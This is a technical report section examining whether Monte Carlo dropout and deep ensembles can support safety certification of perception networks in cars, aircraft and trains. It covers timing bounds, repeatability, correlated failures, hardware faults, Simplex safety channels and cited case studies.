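The clearest approval case that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. It replaces a slower algorithm, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins and the FAA chose it as a low-risk trial at level D and recorded the evidence they agreed was needed in an approved issue paper. The network does not interpret camera images, and Bezzecchi and colleagues don't report a certificate for a finished product. They expected EASA to formally approve its first AI applications by the end of 2025 but didn't name the products.

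None of the guidance, standards or approval cases described here identifies a certified product that relies on MC dropout or a deep ensemble. This is only weak evidence that no such product exists, because manufacturers rarely publish their certification files. Still, a developer who wants to certify either method will find no precedent in these documents.

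## How does the choice of structure affect certification?

Ten dropout passes give the same estimate whether they run in a loop or as one batch, provided they use the same masks. The loop and the batch need different evidence for certification, because the developer also has to show how long the passes can take and what happens when the hardware fails. An assessor would look for four properties. The output has to always meet its deadline, and the same image should always give the same result. Networks meant to catch one another's errors should not fail on the same images, and the system should detect faults in its own hardware.

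The table compares four structures on these properties. Its entries are inferences from the guidance and standards, not rulings by an authority. The last column assumes one processor per member.

| Property | Dropout in sequence | Dropout in a batch | Ensemble in sequence | Ensemble in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest running time | Sum of all passes | One run, exposed to other tasks on the processor | Sum of all members | Slowest member, longer if members share memory |
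| Same verdict every time | Only with controlled masks | Only with controlled masks | Yes, apart from rounding | Yes, apart from rounding |
| Independent errors | No, since all passes share weights | No, since all passes share weights | Partly, if training differs | Partly, if training differs |
| Hardware faults | One processor can spoil every pass | One processor can spoil every pass | One processor can spoil every member | Can mask some faults |

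### Proving the longest running time

A safety argument needs more than the average execution time of a pass. According to *Real-Time Neural Network Inference on a Custom RISC-V Multicore Vector Processor* (2024), certification requirements and limited resources make worst-case execution time analysis necessary for networks in driver assistance and automated driving.

When passes run in sequence, the bound on their total latency is the sum of the bounds for each pass. If a pass takes 10 ms on average but can take up to 14 ms, five passes usually take about 50 ms and have a bound of 70 ms. This bound may be pessimistic, but it is simple to justify because the developer only has to bound one pass at a time.

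Parallel passes compete for memory and caches. A member that never takes more than 14 ms alone may take longer while four others read their weights from the same memory, so the developer has to find the slowest combination of simultaneous passes. Every member also has to finish on time. If each of five members is late in one frame per 1,000 and the delays are independent, at least one is late in about five frames per 1,000.

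Graphics processors make this analysis hard. *DARIS* (2025), which proposes a scheduler for them, notes that methods for predicting worst-case times often either reduce throughput or give overly pessimistic values. It adds that real-time schedulers typically cannot batch inputs, because they have to handle each one immediately. MC dropout should avoid the batching problem, since all copies of a frame are available at once.

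*GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) reports that taking control of each inference away from the central processor reduced the variation in finishing time by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 for three image classifiers. The running time still depended on what was in the cache and on competition for memory.

Other software on the computer can affect response time more than the network does. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (2026) describes a control network that had to respond 1,000 times per second. It missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines when four other processes shared its processor core, and real-time scheduling fixed the problem. Another network in the same study took 89 microseconds per run at 1,000 runs per second but 228 microseconds at 400 runs per second, because the core slowed down under light load. A benchmark that runs passes back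 to back could therefore underestimate the time in a vehicle, where the processor may idle between frames.

The longest time measured in these tests is not a proven upper bound. The RISC-V design makes such a bound easier to prove by giving each processor its own local memory and fixing the order of all accesses to shared memory in advance. Ensemble members running in parallel on such a chip could have a time bound that does not depend on whether their memory accesses happen to collide.

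A late result also lengthens the stopping distance. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) calculate that a car travelling at 48 km/h with a reaction time of one second stops in 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet. Every further 100 ms of computation adds 1.3 metres on either surface.

### If the deadline arrives first

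Suppose the system has 50 ms per frame. It usually completes five passes, but the developer can guarantee only three, since a fourth could end at 56 ms. The safety argument therefore has to hold with three passes.

Using only the passes that have finished lowers the variance estimate on average, because the simple variance formula gives values that are too low when there are few passes. For an object with a true variance of 0.010, it gives 0.0080 on average after five passes and 0.0067 after three. A monitor with a threshold of 0.0075 would typically reject the object after five passes and accept it after three, so it would become more permissive when the computer is overloaded. The small-sample correction described earlier removes this bias.

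*Real-Time Uncertainty Estimation in Computer Vision via Uncertainty-Aware Distribution Distillation* (2020) confirms that fewer dropout samples made both the predictions and the uncertainty estimates worse on road scenes. Klein notes that dropout often needs more passes than more elaborate methods to reach comparable uncertainty estimates, so stopping early may hurt dropout especially.

When some members of an ensemble don't finish in time, it matters which ones are missing as well as how many. If five members always run in the same order, the last ones are missing whenever the computer is busy, and the developer has to validate five systems, from the first member alone up to all five. If the members run on separate processors, any subset may finish in time, which makes 31 combinations. A batch usually produces no output until all its passes have finished.

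A developer using dropout could first run one pass with the masks off, so that the planner has a detection by the deadline, and then add as many samples as time allows. If too few samples finish, the software should report the uncertainty as unknown, and the planner should treat it as high. This requires one extra pass, but it avoids validating every possible number of samples separately.

### Two verdicts on one image

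MC dropout's random masks can make the same image pass on one run and fail on the next. *Deep Bayesian U-Nets for Efficient, Robust and Reliable Post-Disaster Damage Localization* (2020) repeated the same inference ten times because the output can differ even with a fixed number of samples.

Suppose a car brakes when the mean probability of a pedestrian reaches 0.5. For one image, the long-run mean over many dropout passes is 0.51, and single passes have a standard deviation of 0.1. If each run averages ten passes, the car brakes in about 62% of runs, and two runs lead to different decisions about 47% of the time. If the long-run mean were 0.60, fewer than one run in 1,000 would fall below the threshold, so the problem is confined to images whose mean is close to the threshold.

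Monte Carlo dropout's random masks would complicate certification in at least two ways. Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, developers are expected to explain discrepancies in test results, which is hard to do when a result changes by chance. Developers also compare each output of the code on the target computer with that of the original model, and a correct program would fail this comparison if the two used different random masks.

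Fixing the seed of the random number generator makes the masks repeatable. The software has to reset the generator to that seed for each frame or record its state, because one skipped pass would otherwise change every later mask. Investigators could then replay a frame after an accident. However, another seed might give a different result, and a developer who tries twenty seeds and keeps the best one has fitted the seed to the test data. Using the same masks on every frame can also make an error persist. If the network misses a cyclist with one set of masks, it will probably miss the same cyclist in the next frame with those masks, but might not with new ones.

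Storing the masks removes the random number generator from the vehicle, so the developer can test each thinned network as fixed software. This does not prove that the stored masks represent the dropout distribution. With ten masks and a dropout rate of 20%, each unit has a 10.7% chance of never being dropped, so about 107 units in a layer of 1,000 would contribute nothing to the spread of the predictions.

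With a fixed-mask method such as Masksembles, the developer trains exactly the networks that the vehicle runs. These networks can still err on the same images, because they share weights and training data. The fixed masks also make the output repeatable, but repeatable uncertainty estimates can be wrong on unfamiliar images.

Another option is to calculate means and variances in a single pass. *Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation* (2020) applied this approach to dropout and closely matched the results of 10,000 dropout runs. Because the method draws no masks, its output should be repeatable. It had not yet been extended to convolutional networks, and even a perfect approximation would reproduce any error in dropout's own estimate.

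An ensemble uses no random masks. Its outputs can still differ slightly between runs if parallel hardware adds numbers in a different order, which can change the last digits and, very rarely, a decision exactly at the threshold.

### Why an ensemble is not redundancy

Engineers add redundant channels so that a system keeps working, or at least detects the problem, when one of them fails. The benefit depends on how often the channels fail together. If each of two channels fails with probability $p$, and a share $\beta$ of those failures has a cause that affects both, the probability of a joint failure is

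$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta p + \bigl((1-\beta)p\bigr)^2$$

With $p = 0.01$ and independent failures, both channels fail together in 1 of 10,000 cases. If 30% of the failures are shared, the probability that both fail is 0.003 + 0.007², or about 3 in 1,000. The second channel reduces failures only about threefold instead of a hundredfold. A third channel would hardly help if the shared causes affected it too.

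Ensemble members usually share causes of failure in their training data, and they also receive the same camera frame. If every labeller overlooked people in wheelchairs, every member would learn the same mistake. Dropout passes are even less independent because they also share weights. An ensemble's members may still disagree often enough to be useful, but a developer cannot multiply their error rates as if the members were independent channels.

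Averaging the members' answers also differs from redundancy because it doesn't identify which member has failed, so one extreme answer can distort the result. A redundant system needs a rule for detecting and excluding the faulty channel.

Using different designs is a partial remedy. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) notes that ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, proposes ensembles of diverse networks that vote on the result, and adds that the result must arrive in time. But different designs can still share data. Vassilev and colleagues compared five detectors of several types, all pre-trained on COCO. They describe the spread between the detectors as a heuristic substitute for the unknown uncertainty, which is a weaker claim than saying the detectors' errors are independent.

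### Three networks for one railway track

N-version programming is an older safety technique in which several different programs perform the same function and the system compares their results. In *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* (2025), researchers at HTW Berlin applied it to finding the track ahead of a train. They combined a VGG16-UNet, a MobileNet–SegNet and WCID, a small network with about 500,000 weights. All three used the same camera images and training data, and differed only in architecture and some training settings.

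The first way of combining the three networks was to use the output of the most confident one. This selected the best of the three predictions for 57% of the 2,328 test images and the worst for just over 10%. In a dark tunnel, it selected MobileNet–SegNet, which had found no track but had a confidence of 1.0, although the other two networks had found parts of the track.

The second way was to take a majority vote on each pixel. The vote was better than the best single network on 32% of the images. It was worse than the worst network on only 13 images, and never by more than 0.01 in overlap (IoU) with the true track.

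To detect errors, the researchers multiplied the combined confidence by the average overlap between the three predictions. If the pairs overlap by 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, a confidence of 0.98 falls to 0.49, below their rejection threshold of 0.56. The combined confidence was more conservative than the single networks' confidence, but raising the threshold improved the average quality of the accepted predictions only slightly. The researchers also chose their thresholds on the test images, most of which show simple scenes, so performance on new scenes could be worse.

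The study does not report how often the networks failed on the same images. MobileNet–SegNet and WCID were each confidently wrong on 10 test images, and VGG16-UNet on 5. If these failures were independent, the expected number of images that any two networks both got wrong would be less than 0.1, so even two shared images would be strong evidence against independence. The study also does not compare the three architectures with three separately trained copies of one, so it can't show how much the different designs contributed.

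The researchers consider N-version networks a promising path to certification, but they call for evidence that each network meets a basic level of safety and for a better understanding of how the networks' behaviour differs. A developer would need both to put a realistic value of $\beta$ into the two-channel formula.

### Models that hand over difficult images

Networks can also cooperate by specialising. In *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, Aldomà, Brando and colleagues arranged three classifiers in a cascade for German road signs. A second network beside each classifier predicts whether that classifier will be right. If the prediction is below a threshold, the image goes to the next classifier, which the researchers trained on images that earlier stages had rejected. An image that all three stages reject triggers a safety measure.

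| System | Right | Wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier alone | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| First stage of the cascade | 52.7% | 5.6% | 41.7% passed on |
| Complete cascade | 64.1% | 7.9% | 28.0% |

Most of the fall in errors came from rejecting images at the first stage. The later stages classified another 1,739 images and got 17% of them wrong, which increased the system's availability but raised its total errors from 5.6% to 7.9%. The baseline was also weak. The large single network in Njieutcheu Tassi's experiments classified 93.4% of German traffic signs correctly without rejecting any, which suggests fewer errors than the complete cascade made, although the two experiments had different setups.

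### Faults in the hardware

If all passes run on one processor, that processor is a single point of failure, so a fault in it alone can disable the whole function. Repeating passes in sequence can reveal a brief fault that affects only one of them, but a permanently damaged arithmetic unit may affect all of them in the same way.

A memory fault may be harder to detect with dropout than with an ensemble. If a flipped bit changes a stored weight, every dropout pass that uses the weight has the same error, and the passes may agree on a wrong answer. In an ensemble, the same fault changes only one member, and that member's disagreement with the others may reveal the fault. Running the dropout passes as a batch adds a weakness, because one faulty read of a shared weight can spoil all of them, while a loop reads the weight again for each pass.

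Running ensemble members on separate processors can mask some faults. Comparing two processors can reveal a fault but not which one has it, while three allow the system to outvote a faulty one. The rule for combining outputs must also limit the effect of a faulty member. If four members put an aircraft 2.0, 2.1, 2.0 and 2.2 metres from the runway centreline and a faulty fifth gives 40 metres, the mean is 9.7 metres but the median is 2.1. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) uses the median in this way for an ensemble that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway.

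A common test for processor faults runs the same computation twice and compares the results. With Monte Carlo dropout, both runs must use the same random masks, because two processors with different masks give different outputs even when neither has a fault. Repeating the same masks adds no new samples, so a second processor cannot use the same pass both to check the first and to supply extra dropout samples.

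Even when the members of an ensemble run on separate processors, they usually share a camera, a power supply and the software that merges their results. If the camera image froze, every member would receive the same outdated scene, and their predictions could all agree.

### A verified channel beside the network

Another approach is to rely less on the uncertainty estimate. In a Simplex architecture, as in ASTM F3269-17, a simple, verified component can take over from a complex one. Perception Simplex applies this to obstacle detection. A conventional algorithm searches the lidar data for solid objects, and the car brakes if the network has missed one that matters.

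The lidar algorithm has a known limit. It is certain to detect an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

$$y \ge kx + b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With illustrative values of $k = 0.01$ and $b = 0.2$ metres, it would detect everything at least 0.7 metres high at a distance of 50 metres. From this limit and the car's braking distance, the developer can calculate a maximum speed at which the car will stop in time.

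The disadvantage is unnecessary braking, because the lidar algorithm can't determine which lane an object is in. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the two channels exchange information. Before braking, the safety channel can send an obstacle's position to the network's planner and request a new plan. It can also use the lane markings detected by the network to ignore objects far from the car's path, and to release the throttle instead of braking for objects in the next lane.

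Using an unverified output in a verified channel could invalidate the guarantee. Bansal and colleagues prove that the protection against missed obstacles still holds if lane detection is correct and neither function depends on the other. They prohibit the safety channel from using anything that obstacle detection depends on, because one fault could cause errors in both channels.

If lane and obstacle detection both fail, the guarantee no longer applies. Let $f_1$ be the probability that a lane fault alone makes the system fail, $f_2$ the same for a missed obstacle, and $f_3$ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety channel. The probability of failure is then

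$$f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$$

With all three at 0.5, this gives 0.625, compared with 0.5 for Perception Simplex and 0.75 with no safety channel. This case may not be rare, because if lane and obstacle detection share early layers in one large network, a low sun could disturb both outputs even though neither depends on the other.

In simulation, the researchers made the network miss a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car collided in all ten runs with the network alone but always stopped in time with either version of Simplex. When the obstacle was beside the lane, the car completed one route in ten with the older version and seven in ten with the new one. In a separate simulator, where the planner could use the warnings, the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs.

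The proofs assume stationary obstacles and working sensors. Bansal and colleagues argue that the proofs also cover objects moving away from the car, but not crossing pedestrians. Within those limits, the safety argument for obstacles does not rely on MC dropout or an ensemble. A developer could still use either in the main channel so that the safety channel has fewer errors to correct.

### Two networks for runway signs

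If no simple algorithm can serve as the check, a second network may have to. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues designed such a system for assurance level C in *Runway Sign Classifier*, a study by the Technical University of Munich and a contractor at NASA's Ames Research Center. The system could warn pilots or brake automatically if a taxiing aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission.

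The two networks differ far more than the members of a usual ensemble. One is a YOLOv2 detector written in MATLAB, and the other is a Faster R-CNN written in Python. Different people developed them, using images from two different flight simulators. A monitor passes on the first network's result only if the second gives the same sign class and a sufficiently similar bounding box. The monitor would block the result if the networks made different mistakes, so the danger is that both make the same mistake.

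Dmitriev and colleagues argue that two networks developed to level D, together with this monitor, can meet level C. They examined 23 additional objectives for that level:

| How the design addressed them | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Directly | 14 |
| By testing the network model instead of the final code | 4 |
| By relying on the two networks and the monitor | 5 |

The last group includes tracing the network's behaviour back to its requirements and showing that the tests cover the whole network, which nobody yet knows how to do for individual weights. This is the researchers' own analysis, not an authority's approval. It also appears to conflict with EASA's Issue 02, which rules out lowering the assurance level of items within a machine-learning part. An applicant in Europe would probably have to settle this with EASA first.

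The evidence for the monitor is limited. The researchers set its overlap threshold at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, not to catch a stated share of errors. Two boxes offset by half their width would pass, with an overlap of 0.33. The published standard deviation of the overlap, 0.54, is impossible because values between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.66 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.47. The design requires dissimilar hardware, but the researchers tested only the models. They also do not report how often both networks make the same mistake, and both learned from simulated images built to the same requirements.

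### A pass-or-fail test for the estimate

Valentin's framework, from an ETH Zurich master's thesis that became more widely available in 2024, gives the uncertainty estimate a larger role. It combines inherently safe design with run-time error detection. Inherently safe design aims for a network whose internal variables have a known meaning. Run-time error detection includes estimating uncertainty and detecting unfamiliar inputs.

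Valentin argues that a safety-critical system may overstate its uncertainty but must not understate it. For every probability $p$, the interval that the network gives for $p$ should contain the true value at least that often:

$$P\bigl(y \in T_p(x)\bigr) \ge p$$

The test runs on all the data and then on subgroups, such as images from one time of day, because errors at dusk can cancel out errors at noon. Each subgroup needs about 10,000 samples to keep the chance of wrongly failing a perfect model below 1%. Even a perfect model is likely to fail some tests by chance when there are many, so the framework rejects a model only if a perfect one would have less than a 0.1% chance of failing at least that many. With 40 tests, the framework would allow up to three failures.

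This replaces a vague request for confidence with a decision that an assessor can check. But Valentin suggests a tolerance of 10%, which is large for a safety claim. An interval that should contain the truth 99% of the time could pass while containing it only about 89% of the time, so it would miss the truth about eleven times as often as stated. A model that always gives very wide intervals would also pass, so an assessor would need to limit their width too.

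Valentin proposes an ensemble to detect unfamiliar inputs, on which the estimate itself may be wrong. Each member uses a different activation function in one layer. The members therefore differ by design, but they still train on the same images.

### Can an uncertainty estimate earn safety credit?

An uncertainty estimate receives safety credit if the developer may count on it when calculating how often the system will fail dangerously. The case for credit is that the developer can measure a monitor's miss rate, as with any other fault detector. Valentin's test could serve as an acceptance rule, and Dmitriev and colleagues already use disagreement between two networks to justify objectives they could not meet directly.

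A small credit needs much less evidence than a large one. If a monitor catches all 29 independent dangerous errors in a test, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in ten. The developer could then claim a tenfold reduction in undetected errors, provided that the test errors resemble those in service. Showing with the same confidence that the monitor misses fewer than one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 errors without a miss.

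The opposing view is that an uncertainty estimate can only support other evidence. Bansal and colleagues write that methods such as deep ensembles can flag unreliable outputs but provide no deterministic guarantee. The proviso about test errors is also hard to meet. Fog may make every ensemble member miss the same pedestrian, so a catch rate measured in clear weather would not apply. On this view, developers can use the estimate to choose new training data, narrow the operating conditions or slow the vehicle, while the safety argument rests on a verified channel or evidence about the network itself.

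The arguments for credit support a modest reduction within well-tested conditions, but not treating an ensemble as a second independent channel. This is a judgement from the evidence, and an authority could decide otherwise. Any credit would apply only to the configuration the developer tested. Moving from a loop to a batch would require new analyses of timing and hardware faults, and cutting the number of dropout samples from ten to five would require measuring the monitor's miss rate again.
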